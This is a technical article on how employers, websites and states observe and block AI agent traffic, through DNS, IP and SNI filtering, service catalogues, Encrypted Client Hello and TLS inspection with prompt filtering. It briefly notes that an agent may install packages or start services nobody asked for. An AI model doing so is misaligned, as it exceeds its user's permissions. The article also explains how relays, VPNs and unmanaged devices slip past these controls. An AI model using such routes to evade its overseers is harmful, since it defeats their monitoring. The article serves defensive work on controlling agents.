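# Detecting and controlling AI agent traffic at the network layer

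## What a network can see of an AI agent, and what a policy needs

An AI agent is software in which a language model runs in a loop, choosing actions that tools carry out. Employers want to know which agents their staff run and what data those agents send out. Websites want to turn some automated visitors away. Governments want to keep certain AI services out of their territory, or stop certain countries from using services based at home. All of them have turned to the network because most agents have to send traffic across one, and its operator can watch or block that traffic without the user's cooperation. Firewalls and filtering proxies did this for ordinary web traffic long before language models existed. How well they do it for agents depends on what an agent's traffic reveals and how much the enforcer must know to apply a particular rule.

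### One task, two kinds of traffic

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts this wording. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) breaks the idea into three conditions that can be checked on a machine: the software reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system or a browser. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, meets these conditions, and so does an analyst's script of a few dozen lines that runs such a loop with such tools. A chatbot that only answers questions does not.

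In the loop Pirch and colleagues describe, the program around the model builds a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request, and passes the list to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the list, and passes the list back to the model.

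Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on a company laptop to upgrade an outdated package and fix whatever breaks. The first call sends this request to the model, which returns an instruction to read the project's files. The second call sends those files, and the model returns an instruction to get the package's release notes, which the agent fetches from a public website. After the third call, the agent downloads the new version from a package registry. After the fourth, it runs the project's tests, and after the fifth, it uploads the corrected code to a hosting service. The sixth call returns a short message that the job is done.

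That makes six exchanges with the model service (agent-to-model traffic), three connections to the release notes, the registry and the code host (agent-to-site traffic), and two actions, reading files and running tests, that don't use the network. Company source code left the laptop in the second model call, although the tool that read it never went online, so a rule about confidential data has to cover agent-to-model traffic. The agent changes things in the outside world over agent-to-site traffic, where its connections look like the developer's own. For example, the developer would have caused the same connection to the registry by typing the install command by hand.

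Some agents don't fit this division. An agent that uses a model stored on the laptop has no agent-to-model traffic for an outsider to see, and an agent that runs entirely in a provider's cloud opens its connections from that cloud.

### What TLS hides, and from whom

Almost all of this traffic runs over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic and proves the server's identity. Before encryption starts, the device has to find the server and agree with it on an encryption method, and those steps reveal information to the network.

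The device first asks a DNS resolver to translate a server's name into a numeric IP address. Whoever runs the resolver learns the name, and so does anyone on the path to it unless the device encrypts its DNS queries. The device then opens a connection to that IP address, which every router on the way must read to deliver the packets. The client then sends an opening message that lists the TLS versions, encryption methods and extensions it supports. In an ordinary connection, this message also gives the server name unencrypted, in a field known as SNI. Encrypted Client Hello, a TLS extension standardised in March 2026, hides that name where both sides support it. Different software offers different options, so an observer can reduce the list to a short code, a TLS client fingerprint such as JA3 or JA4, which characterises the software library behind the connection.

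From there on, the content is encrypted, so the prompt, the source code and the model's answer are readable only where the connection ends. In TLS 1.3, the current version, the server's certificate is encrypted too. Packet sizes, directions and times stay visible, and they reveal more than one might expect.

An employer's gateway, a proxy that the organisation routes its traffic through, sits closest to the agent. It can see both kinds of traffic and usually tie them to a device or a login. It cannot see which program on the device opened a connection, and Canale and Soulis point out that it misses traffic from laptops outside the corporate network unless they run a proxy client. If the organisation uses TLS inspection, the device's connection ends at the proxy, which decrypts the content, checks it and re-encrypts it before sending it on. Without inspection, the gateway sees only names,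 addresses, fingerprints and packet sizes.

An internet provider, or a state acting through its providers, has the same outer signals but less context. An office often shares one public IP address, so the provider can identify the company but not the employee. If a customer's traffic travels inside an encrypted tunnel, the provider sees only a single connection to the tunnel's operator, not the names and addresses inside it. A state, however, can order many providers to apply the same filter.

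The receiving website has the opposite view. The connection ends at the site or its content-delivery network, so the site reads every request in full, along with the order and pace of requests and any login. It never sees the traffic between the agent and the model. It sees an IP address, a fingerprint and a pattern of clicks, but nothing in the connection proves whether a person or a model chose the next click. The company that runs the model is in the best position. Each call to the model includes the tool results so far, so the company can reconstruct much of the agent's activity on the site without carrying that traffic.

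### Five policies as things to observe

People write AI policies in terms of services, data, agents and customers, but networks handle addresses, names and packets. The table translates five common rules into network terms.

| Policy, and who usually enforces it | What the enforcer must know | What the traffic provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unapproved AI service (employer) | The real destination of agent-to-model traffic, and the account in use | IP address, DNS query, SNI | The account; the true provider, if an intermediary resells the model under another name |
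| No confidential data sent to AI (employer) | The content of each request to a model | Destination and volume of the upload | The content, unless the employer decrypts it |
| Only approved agents (employer) | Which program opened the connection, and for which user | Destination, device, TLS client fingerprint | The program's identity |
| No agents on this website (the website) | Whether a model is choosing the visitor's actions | Full requests, source address, fingerprint, timing | The agent-to-model traffic, and any proof of who is acting |
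| No access for a given country or customer (AI service or state) | Where the user is and who they are | Source address; for the AI service, also account details | The person or firm behind a shared address or a reseller |

The first rule is easy to apply to a short list of forbidden services, but accounts complicate it. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) cites Verizon's annual breach report, which found that 67% of users reach AI services from corporate devices through non-corporate accounts. A personal account and a company account at the same provider usually share a service address (the domain name or IP address at which the service answers), so a gateway that checks only domain names will let both through.

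The rule about approved agents has a similar ambiguity. Canale and Soulis note that an unapproved script and an approved application look the same on the network if they call the same provider. Fingerprints help a little, but many programs share a library.

Decryption fills the largest gap in the table, the one about confidential data, but an enforcer who reads every message still judges each one separately. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that this suits agents poorly, because they can do harm through a series of steps that are each allowed. An agent may have permission to read a confidential record and to send an external email, yet an organisation may want to forbid the email once the agent has read the record. A filter that keeps no record of the earlier step cannot enforce that rule. Tallam therefore treats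 the network as one of four places to enforce a decision, alongside identity, the device and the data, and puts the decision itself elsewhere. That seems right for the employer's rules, but a website or a state cannot do the same because it controls neither the device nor the agent.

### Who the policy is up against

The careless user does not know the rule or does not think about it. Canale and Soulis take this person as their main case, since most unapproved use comes from people who want to get work done and hide nothing. They add the builder, who also hides nothing but writes an agent instead of installing one. Such an agent has no product name or installer, so the destination of its traffic may be the best clue that it exists. A simple block with an explanation can do much to stop unapproved use by both groups.

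The deliberately evasive user knows the rule and wants the tool anyway. The observer then either cannot link the traffic to its true destination or cannot see the device at all. This user usually means the employer no harm and could lose their job, so the chance of being caught is some deterrent.

A malicious user wants the outcome the rule exists to prevent, such as stolen data, an attack on a website, or access to a model that a government has withheld. They will spend time and money on getting past the control, and may need to succeed only once. A control that catches nine in ten careless users can work well for an employer and still be useless against malicious users.

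Canale and Soulis also list the agent itself as an actor. It runs with its user's permissions and can install packages, start services or schedule scripts that nobody asked for. Even when a conscientious employee uses an approved agent, the agent can therefore open connections that break the policy and that neither the employee nor the employer chose.

### How common unapproved use is

Recent survey estimates of unapproved AI use at work, often called shadow AI, range from a fifth of employees to almost nine in ten, largely because the questions differ. At the low end, a Lenovo survey of 6,000 full-time employees at large organisations found that between one-fifth and one-third used AI outside the IT department's control (Help Net Security, *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*). BlackFog, a security vendor with an interest in a high number, surveyed 2,000 employees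 in the UK and the US, and 49% said they used tools their employer had not approved (IT Brief New Zealand, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026). In October, *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) likewise reported that half of workers use unapproved tools every month.

The highest figure comes from Gartner (2026), which found that 88% of employees who have company AI also use personal AI tools for work. Dynamic Business reports that the survey covered 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries. Many employers allow personal tools, so the figure does not measure unauthorized use.

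The summary at the top of Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that employee use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%, but the body of the announcement gives the rise from 15% to 45% for frequent use of AI tools in general. The passage that National Law Review quotes from the full report also describes the 45% as regular users, "authorized or not". If the 67% with non-corporate accounts are a share of those regular users, about 30% of employees use AI through accounts their employer does not manage, which is close to Lenovo's upper figure. Between a quarter and a half of office staff seems a fair estimate from the 2026 evidence.

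It is harder to say how many of them are evasive. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned tools. An older and larger study, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025, covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, of whom 58% used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Canale and Soulis cite its findings that 44% had broken their employer's AI policy and 61% had avoided revealing their use. *Nearly half of workers using AI at work admit to doing so*, which the study's researchers wrote for Fast Company Middle East, attributes the admissions of inappropriate use to workers who use AI. If the 44% also counts only those workers, it amounts to about a quarter of all workers. Most people who hide their AI use from a manager probably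 don't disguise their traffic, and still connect to a well-known service under its own name, where a gateway can see them.

These surveys mostly cover AI tools of any kind, and agents are a smaller, faster-growing part. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 people, 30% of regular AI users reported agents integrated into their company's workflows, up from 13% a year earlier. That figure includes approved agents. The share is likely higher among developers. Canale and Soulis cite a scan of nearly 10,000 developer environments by the security company Snyk, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

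IBM's 2026 study of 602 organisations, all of which had already suffered a breach, found unapproved AI in 43% of security incidents, more than double the year before, Cybersecurity Dive reports. More than two-thirds of the organisations had no process for limiting unapproved AI.

### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Any control that tries to detect agents will miss some and wrongly flag some other traffic. Its recall, r, is the share of agent traffic it catches, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of other traffic it flags. The base rate, b, is the share of all observed traffic that comes from agents. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be calculated from these three.

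Out of N connections, b·N come from agents, and the detector flags r·b·N of those. The remaining (1−b)·N do not, and it flags f·(1−b)·N of them by mistake. Dividing the correct flags by all flags, N cancels:

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1−b))

Most flags are correct only if r·b is larger than f·(1−b), where r is recall, b is the base rate and f is the false-positive rate. When agents are rare, 1−b is close to 1, so the false-positive rate has to be smaller than the base rate, however good the recall. Recall and the false-positive rate can be measured in a laboratory, but the base rate depends on where the detector is deployed. It may be high on a software team's laptops and tiny on a national backbone, so a detector that works well on the laptops can be useless on the backbone.

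The survey figures above cannot stand in for b because they count people, and an employee who uses an agent every day also produces a great deal of other traffic. The base rate also changes over time. Verizon reports that traffic from AI crawlers, which collect web pages in bulk, is growing by 21% a month while human-led traffic grows by 0.3%, so a website's estimate from last spring may already be far off.

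How precise a detector must be depends on what happens after it flags something. If the flag only adds a line to a log, a false positive takes an analyst a few minutes to check. Canale and Soulis warn that if a detector interrupts users with a notice at every software build, they will stop trusting it within a day. If a website blocks flagged visitors, each false positive turns away a person, and the site may never find out.

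## Allowing and blocking AI services by their network address

An employer can enforce a rule against unapproved AI services without detecting agents. It can compare the destination of every connection with a list, whatever program opened it, and block those the list rules out. A device reveals the destination when it looks up the server's name, when it sends the first packet, and when it starts TLS.

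### Filtering by DNS, by IP address and by SNI

When a coding agent on a company laptop calls a model provider, the laptop's DNS resolver can check the provider's name against a blocklist if the company runs that resolver. A listed domain usually covers all its subdomains. On a match, the resolver replies that the name does not exist or returns the address of a page that explains the policy. Either way, the agent doesn't get the provider's IP address and cannot connect. The explanation page works badly for encrypted sites because the company's server cannot prove that it is the provider, so the browser shows a certificate warning instead. DNS filtering takes few resources and works without reading TLS traffic. It fails if the device uses a different resolver, so the company also has to block outside resolvers, including those that accept encrypted queries.

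Once the device has an address, a firewall can compare the destination of the first packet with a list of IP addresses. This works well for the few providers that reserve addresses for their AI service. Anthropic documents such ranges for its API, and Canale and Soulis use them to recognise connections to it without DNS information. However, an earlier version of their list lacked Anthropic's range for IPv6, the newer address format, so a firewall using that list to block the API would have let every IPv6 connection to the API through.

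Other providers use a content-delivery network, whose servers relay traffic for many unrelated sites from the same addresses. An observer can't turn such an address back into a name without knowing what the device looked up beforehand. Canale and Soulis kept agents connected to four of these services (OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq) for six minutes at a time, and checked every 15 seconds whether the laptop's cache of recent DNS answers still linked the connection to the provider. The link held in 168 of 288 checks and never beyond 295 seconds, although every connection stayed open. A company that logs its resolver's answers keeps the link for longer, but its firewall still can't distinguish two sites at the same address.

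The third check comes when the device sends its opening TLS message. The firewall reads the server name in the SNI field and drops the connection if the name is on the list. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method became common because TLS 1.3 encrypted the server's certificate, which filters had read under TLS 1.2. SNI filtering needs no software on the device, so schools and employers can apply it to phones and laptops they do not own. However, the client fills in the field, and the name can differ from the service that answers. Careful filters therefore open their own connection to the server, read its certificate and look up the site's category before they decide.

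### Blocklists, allowlists and catalogues

A blocklist stops traffic to listed destinations and lets everything else through, while an allowlist permits only listed destinations. An allowlist therefore stops a new AI service by default, whereas a blocklist has no effect on it until someone updates the list. Because an allowlist also stops every new website that somebody needs for work, it suits a server with one fixed job better than an office laptop.

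Campling and colleagues describe a strict form, which vendors sell as zero-trust DNS. Devices must use the organisation's resolver, which answers only for permitted names, and the firewall blocks all outbound traffic except to addresses that the resolver has returned. This is weaker for content-delivery networks, where many sites share an address. Once the firewall opens a shared address for one permitted site, it must also check SNI to block the others.

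Many employers want a looser rule that allows the open web but only approved AI services. This requires a blocklist of all other AI services, and the filter will miss any that the employer hasn't listed.

Security vendors sell such lists as catalogues of cloud applications. According to Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores*, Defender for Cloud Apps compares a customer's traffic logs with a catalogue of over 31,000 applications, each scored on more than 90 risk factors. An administrator marks applications as sanctioned or unsanctioned, and a linked product on the customer's devices then blocks the addresses of the unsanctioned ones. Microsoft says it covers more than 1,000 generative AI applications. Sela (2025), in *Discover risks in AI model providers and MCP servers with Microsoft Defender*, gave a higher total of over 35,000 applications and announced new categories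 for model providers and for public servers that use the Model Context Protocol. One reason for the new categories was that developers can easily switch a coding assistant to an unsanctioned provider.

However large the catalogue is, by default the product "can't discover apps that aren't in the catalog", according to Microsoft, although customers can add their own entries or suggest new ones. Microsoft also says that blocking a listed application can be inconsistent, because vendors add and change addresses and use different ones for the web, desktop and mobile versions.

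The catalogue that Canale and Soulis published in November 2026 shows that there are many AI services besides the well-known ones. It has 184 entries, each of which is a host name, a domain and all its subdomains, or an address range.

| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 50 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek |
| Inference platform | 29 | Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI |
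| Web assistant | 28 | ChatGPT, Claude.ai, Perplexity |
| Aggregator | 25 | OpenRouter, Requesty, Poe API |
| Developer tool | 24 | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf |
| Agent infrastructure | 11 | Browserbase, hosted tool servers |
| Gateway | 8 | Portkey, Cloudflare AI Gateway |
| Relay | 7 | Publicly known resellers |
| Model download | 2 | Ollama registry, Hugging Face |

Model providers account for little more than a quarter of the entries. Inference platforms, which host openly available models, account for 69 entries together with aggregators, gateways and relays. An employer who blocked only the well-known developers would leave all of those open. Canale and Soulis report that service addresses and product names change monthly, and compare maintaining the list to maintaining antivirus signatures.

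### Where a list of addresses goes wrong

The simplest difficulty is that AI services can share IP addresses with unrelated sites. A company that blocks an address at a content-delivery network to stop one AI service also blocks the other sites there. If it leaves the address open, the service stays reachable unless a check of the domain name catches it. Eight hosts in the catalogue, including huggingface.co, also serve traffic unrelated to AI under the same name. Canale and Soulis treat a connection to one of these hosts, by itself, as weak evidence at most, and an employer who blocks them can expect complaints from people who were not calling a model.

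Cloud platforms resell models under customer-specific domain names. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI gives each customer its own subdomain, so the name in the traffic identifies a customer account but gives little information about the model. A company that allows the whole parent domain also allows employees' private subscriptions and every other customer's deployment. Blocking the parent domain breaks the company's own deployment and any supplier software on its laptops that calls an Azure OpenAI deployment. A workable rule allows the company's own subdomain by its exact name and blocks the rest, with exceptions for suppliers that someone has to maintain.

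An aggregator resells many providers' models through one address. OpenRouter offers hundreds, and the destination address doesn't show which one a request is for. A company filtering by address alone must therefore allow or block all of them, even if it accepts some providers and rejects others. For a rule about where data may go, blocking is usually right, because the aggregator also receives the data.

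Relays are harder to identify because they pass on a provider's model under an unrelated domain name. The catalogue's seven relay entries cover only publicly known ones. When Canale and Soulis tested an agent that used an unlisted relay, their Windows detector missed it because nothing marked the remote server as a model service. Blocking known relays causes almost no disruption, but a new relay needs only a new domain name to avoid the block. The employer also loses track of who reads the prompts, since the relay's operator may have no contract with either the employer or the model provider.

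When traffic goes through a VPN, the filter can act only on the tunnel operator's address. Lists of VPN services, like lists of AI services, omit small and private ones. Blocking all tunnels would also stop a consultant from reaching a client's network. An employer who manages the laptops can control which VPN software runs on them, which is more direct than guessing from addresses.

An employer often can't block AI features inside approved software by address without disabling the software too. A text editor or customer database may send a document to its vendor's server, which then calls a model from the vendor's data centre, so the employer's network carries only the connection to the approved application. Some vendors use separate addresses for the AI feature or for different subscriptions, and a filter can act on those. The catalogue, for example, lists personal, Business and Enterprise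 versions of GitHub Copilot. Where there are no separate addresses, the employer has to rely on the application's settings or on the contract with its vendor.

### What Encrypted Client Hello removes

Until recently, filters could use SNI to distinguish sites that share an address. The standard *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (RFC 9849; Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) defines a way to encrypt SNI. The client needs a key before it connects, and *Bootstrapping TLS Encrypted ClientHello with DNS Service Bindings* (RFC 9848; Schwartz, Bishop and Nygren) specifies how the client gets that key from DNS.

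1. The operator of the server that receives the connections, often a content-delivery network, creates a key pair. It publishes the public key, together with a harmless "public name", in a DNS entry called an HTTPS record for each site it serves.
2. The client looks up this record along with the site's IP address.
3. The client writes an inner opening message, which contains the real server name, and encrypts it with the public key. It then places the result inside an outer opening message whose SNI field gives only the public name.
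4. The server decrypts the inner message and continues with it. If it cannot, it answers the outer message instead. The client then sends no application data on that connection and may try again with a fresh key from the server.

A firewall that reads SNI now finds the public name, which is cloudflare-ech.com for sites behind Cloudflare, a large content-delivery network. Blocking that name would cut off every site that shares it. Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues found in *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* that a single Cloudflare key often covered more than a million domains. They note that Russia has blocked the name anyway.

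The public name also doesn't reliably identify who runs the server. Hajda and colleagues found google.com used as the public name in eight configurations on Amazon machines in Tokyo and three at the hosting company Hetzner in Helsinki. A firewall that relied on the name alone would classify these servers as Google's.

Dropping every connection that contains the ECH extension would not help either. Browsers that support ECH also send a random dummy version of the extension to servers that don't, so that it does not stand out. In 2025 Firefox was sending more than 60 billion dummies and about 180 million real ones a day, a ratio of more than 300 to one.

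Rescorla and colleagues write that ECH is "not in itself sufficient to protect the identity of the server". The IP address is still visible, and it identifies any site that doesn't share its address. The DNS query still carries the true name to the resolver, and checks on whether a certificate is still valid can also reveal the site. Schwartz and colleagues write that an observer who can list the K domains sharing a key can guess the right one with a probability of at least 1/K, and can often do better by weighing each site's popularity or analysing the traffic. For a small operator with one site, K is 1, so ECH does not hide which site a client is visiting.

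### How widely sites and software use it

In February 2025, Hajda and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains and found ECH on 1.1 million (8.2%). Cloudflare, which had turned ECH on by default for its free-plan customers, served 99.99% of those domains. In July 2025, 15.6% of the responsive sites among the top million published an ECH key. About one in five Firefox users made at least one ECH connection a day, but the share of connections that used ECH was far smaller, as the count of dummies shows.

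These measurements predate the final ECH standard, published in March 2026. Soon afterward, Feisty Duck's *ECH is done but can we make it work* still named Cloudflare as the only server-side supporter, but noted that OpenSSL, the encryption library on the vast majority of servers, had just added ECH in version 4.0. Other hosts will probably adopt ECH too, but slowly.

Agents probably lag behind browsers in supporting ECH. Chrome, Edge and Firefox support it, but many home-made agents run in Python or Node.js, which normally use OpenSSL. An analyst's script may therefore send the provider's name unencrypted from a laptop whose browser encrypts it. Sites that advertise ECH can also leave some requests unprotected. Hajda and colleagues loaded 150,778 such sites in a specially equipped Firefox. The first connection protected the name in 97% of cases, but 8.9% of the sites had at least one unprotected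 request to the same registered domain, often to a subdomain such as www, cdn or api.

### Options for an organisation that manages its devices

An organisation that controls both its resolver and its devices can keep filtering by name. Cloudflare's *ECH Protocol* advises such networks to apply their policies at the DNS resolver, which receives the true name even if TLS later hides it. To keep SNI filters working, the resolver can remove the ECH key from its answers or, preferably, answer that no HTTPS record exists. Without the key, the client normally sends an ordinary opening message. Schwartz and colleagues recommend that clients abandon a connection when they detect someone blocking these records on the path, but concede that the resolver itself can always withhold them. Of the 1.1 million ECH records that Hajda and colleagues found, only 15 had DNS signatures, which help a device detect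 tampering.

The organisation can also turn ECH off in the browser. Firefox has had an administrator setting for this since version 127, according to Mozilla's *DisableEncryptedClientHello*, although the browser still sends the ECH extension but doesn't use it. Edge has a similar setting, which Microsoft describes as temporary until it has final controls. Rescorla and colleagues accept disabling ECH by group policy as one approach for managed workplaces, and mention decrypting the connection at a proxy as another.

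Campling and colleagues note that these measures don't cover personal and guest devices, non-browser programs whose TLS library supports ECH but offers no way to turn it off, or compromised machines inside the network. They expect some institutions to ban personal devices or require proxy software on them, and some internet providers to fall back on IP blocking, which also blocks unrelated services. Their paper is an individual draft, not a standard, and two of its five authors are listed with Broadcom, which sells network filters. But their argument is persuasive for a school that filters pupils' own phones by SNI, because the school doesn't control the phones or, in many cases, the resolver they use. The argument is much weaker for an employer with managed laptops, where ECH mostly moves the filtering from the firewall to the resolver.

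### One permitted provider, six routes

A hypothetical company permits Anthropic and no other AI provider. It manages its laptops, forces them to use its own resolver, blocks outside resolvers and has turned ECH off. It can enforce the rule by blocking the 184 catalogue entries, except Anthropic's own, and leaving the rest of the web open, or by using a strict allowlist of Anthropic and the sites and applications that staff need. Both methods block requests to OpenAI's own address. The results for six other routes are as follows.

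| Route to a model | Catalogue as blocklist | Strict allowlist | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own address | Passes | Passes | Personal accounts pass too |
| Another provider's model in a private Azure subdomain | Blocked | Blocked | A supplier's tool may need the same parent domain |
| An aggregator in the catalogue | Blocked | Blocked | An aggregator missing from the catalogue passes the blocklist |
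| A relay under an unlisted name | Passes | Blocked | On the blocklist, neither the model nor the relay's operator is known |
| A VPN to an unlisted operator | Passes | Blocked | The allowlist also stops a client's VPN until somebody approves it |
| An AI feature in the approved office software | Passes | Passes | The vendor may use any model |

The blocklist stops two of the five routes the company wants closed, and the allowlist stops four. This count understates the blocklist's value, because most staff who break the rule do so openly and go straight to a well-known service. The blocklist will also catch the analyst whose script calls a listed provider under the provider's own name, but it does little against an employee determined to use something else.

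The allowlist gives a better result but interferes with ordinary work. A coding agent upgrading a package needs the site with the release notes, the package registry and the code host, and the next upgrade may need a documentation site that nobody has approved. A software team would constantly file requests for new sites, and an administrator who approves them in a hurry may let in a relay. Staff who use a dozen known applications, such as those in a call centre, would hardly notice the list.

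Neither list stops personal accounts at Anthropic, because the company has to decrypt the connection to tell them from its own.

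## Inspecting encrypted connections to AI services

A proxy has to read the request inside the encrypted connection to tell an employee's personal Claude account from the company's. TLS inspection lets it do so, and the device accepts the inspection because the company changed the device's settings in advance.

### How the proxy gets in between

A device recognises a genuine server by its certificate, which a certificate authority has signed. Operating systems and browsers come with a list of authorities to trust, in the form of root certificates, and an administrator can add to it. Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, describe how inspection products use this list:

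1. The administrator installs the proxy's own root certificate on every device the company manages.
2. When an agent on a laptop connects to Anthropic, the proxy answers in Anthropic's place. It creates a certificate for Anthropic's domain name on the spot and signs it with its own key.
3. The laptop finds the matching root certificate in its list and completes the connection with the proxy.
4. The proxy opens a second TLS connection to the real Anthropic server. It has to check that server's certificate, because the laptop no longer can.
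5. The proxy decrypts each request from the laptop, applies the company's rules and sends the request on over the second connection. Anthropic's answers take the same route back.

Users are unlikely to notice the interception unless they check who issued the certificate. The provider might notice, because the proxy's connection to it carries the proxy's TLS client fingerprint instead of the agent's. Durumeric and colleagues measured interception this way, by looking for opening TLS messages that did not match the browser named in the request.

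### What a request to a model reveals

Every model call repeats the conversation so far, so one late request can contain most of a task. By the coding agent's fourth call during the package upgrade, the proxy can read the model name, the agent's standing instructions, its tool descriptions, the developer's request, the source files, the release notes, and the API key or login token that identifies the account. Attached images and documents are encoded in the same request, so a filter has to decode them before searching them.

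The proxy can also read the model's responses, including instructions to run commands, before they reach the agent. By withholding a response, it can block a command on the laptop even if the command itself would not use the network.

Some of the most sensitive text sent to AI services is program output that no user typed. Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, analysed 17,022 add-ons for agents and traced 73.5% of the credential leaks to debug logging. Agent frameworks put whatever a program prints into the model's context, so a password that a script prints during testing is sent with the next model call.

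The proxy has a less complete view of agent-to-site traffic, even after decryption. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) applied the same policy at four places, including a network proxy and a check inside the agent's own code. The proxy receives only a request's destination and the top-level fields of its body, and it could not carry 367 of the 1,540 test cases. On the rest, its decisions matched those of the check inside the agent. Shaw built the system being tested, and the test cases were synthetic.

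### Allowing company accounts and refusing personal ones

According to Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*, the company's proxy adds a line, called a header, to each request, listing the identifiers of the organisations the company permits. Anthropic's server returns an error if the account behind the request doesn't match one of them, so the proxy doesn't have to identify the account's owner. The check covers the website, the desktop application, API keys and login tokens, so it also applies to an analyst's script that uses a personal key. Anthropic tells administrators to make the proxy overwrite any such header already in the request, so that only the company's value reaches the server.

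OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes the same method for ChatGPT. If an employee belongs to both an approved and a personal workspace, the personal one disappears from the choices without notice. People can also use ChatGPT without logging in, which the company has to block separately by a URL path that only a decrypting proxy can read.

The method is older than AI chatbots, and Cloudflare documents equivalent headers for Microsoft and Google Workspace accounts. According to *Configure Custom Headers* (2026) from Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft now has instructions for restricting ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub accounts with its own network product. At the end of August the feature was in preview and required TLS inspection.

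For the company that permits only Anthropic, the header closes the gap left by blocklists and allowlists. It works only where the provider supports it, and only for traffic that reaches the proxy. Anthropic warns in its instructions for government customers that it does not restrict requests from devices off the network, because they carry no header.

### Finding sensitive data in prompts

A filter that finds sensitive data can block the request, mask the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and put the originals back into the answer. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes these three settings in a gateway that the payment company PayPal runs and that its own applications and developers call directly. Masking can spoil the task, since a model can't apply an age limit to a hidden date of birth. Realistic substitutes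 avoid this problem. PayPal's engineers publish no accuracy figures and write that filtering "reduces exposure rather than guaranteeing" that nothing sensitive gets out.

Most older filters search for patterns, such as sixteen digits in a row. In *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026), every wrong block came from a number in the same format as a sensitive one, such as an order reference that looked like a card number. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, flags every date as a date of birth, so only 51% of the dates it flagged in the 1,124 queries in *SurrogateShield* (2026) were actually dates of birth.

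Passwords and keys are even harder to identify, because developers often write dummy ones. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched real conversations about code and found 1,380 containing text that matched the pattern of a secret. A small trained classifier reduced these to 209, and a manual check found real secrets in 111. Users had supplied the secrets in 84 of those. If the classifier discarded no real secrets, only about one in twelve pattern matches was genuine.

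Pattern matching also misses a lot of sensitive information, because a medical history or an unannounced merger has no fixed format. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio, which combines patterns with a model that recognises names, found 7% of the most sensitive items, such as health and criminal records. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found about three-quarters. The records were general text rather than prompts.

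*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) tested a language model as a filter for coding agents. The model reads each prompt alongside a 106-line policy in plain language, then allows it, blocks it or sends it for review. In a test of 927 prompts, it missed 13 of the 368 it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 17 of the 559 harmless ones. With three other models, the same policy stopped only 64% to 90% of the prompts it should have. The prompts were generated from templates, and in the full set more than a quarter of those marked for blocking were attempts to manipulate the filter, not leaks of data.

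*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much false positive rates depend on the test prompts. A pattern filter produced no false positives on prompts with personal data, but flagged half of the harmless prompts in a small set of business scenarios. The paper's more complex system flagged 79% of those harmless prompts, although the introduction gives a rate below 12%.

| Study | Filter | Test material | Sensitive items caught | Mistakes on harmless material |
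|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* | Patterns | Deliberately difficult cases | 69% | 27% of blocks were wrong |
| Desai and colleagues | Patterns | Prompts with personal data | 67% | None |
| Desai and colleagues | Patterns | About 50 business prompts | 68% | 50% of harmless prompts flagged |
| Vats and colleagues | Presidio | Most sensitive items in general text | 7% | Not reported for these items |
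| Vats and colleagues | GPT-4.1; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same | 74%; 77% | Not reported for these items |
| Park and colleagues | Best of four language models | 927 coding prompts | 96.5% | 3.0% of harmless prompts flagged |

Even with the best result in the table, a filter would block many harmless prompts. If one prompt in a hundred contains something sensitive, then out of 10,000 prompts the filter catches 97 of the 100 sensitive ones and also flags 297 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in four is right. That is tolerable for a warning that the user can dismiss, but it is a poor basis for blocking. Blocking makes more sense for data that the company can recognise exactly, such as the format of its own access keys.

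A false positive is more disruptive in agent traffic because each call repeats the earlier conversation. A harmless file that triggers the filter will trigger it again on every later call unless the proxy records that someone has cleared it. The filter that Park and colleagues tested took a median of 0.67 seconds per prompt, which adds up to more than half a minute of delay over fifty calls. It checked only the prompts that developers submitted, whereas a proxy would also have to judge files and command output. None of these studies measured accuracy on complete agent requests.

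### Connections that the proxy cannot read

A device that the company doesn't manage has no copy of the proxy's root certificate, so it rejects the proxy's substitute certificate and the connection fails. For a visitor's laptop or an employee's own phone, the company must either block the AI service or let its traffic through unread. If the phone uses its mobile connection, the company doesn't see the traffic.

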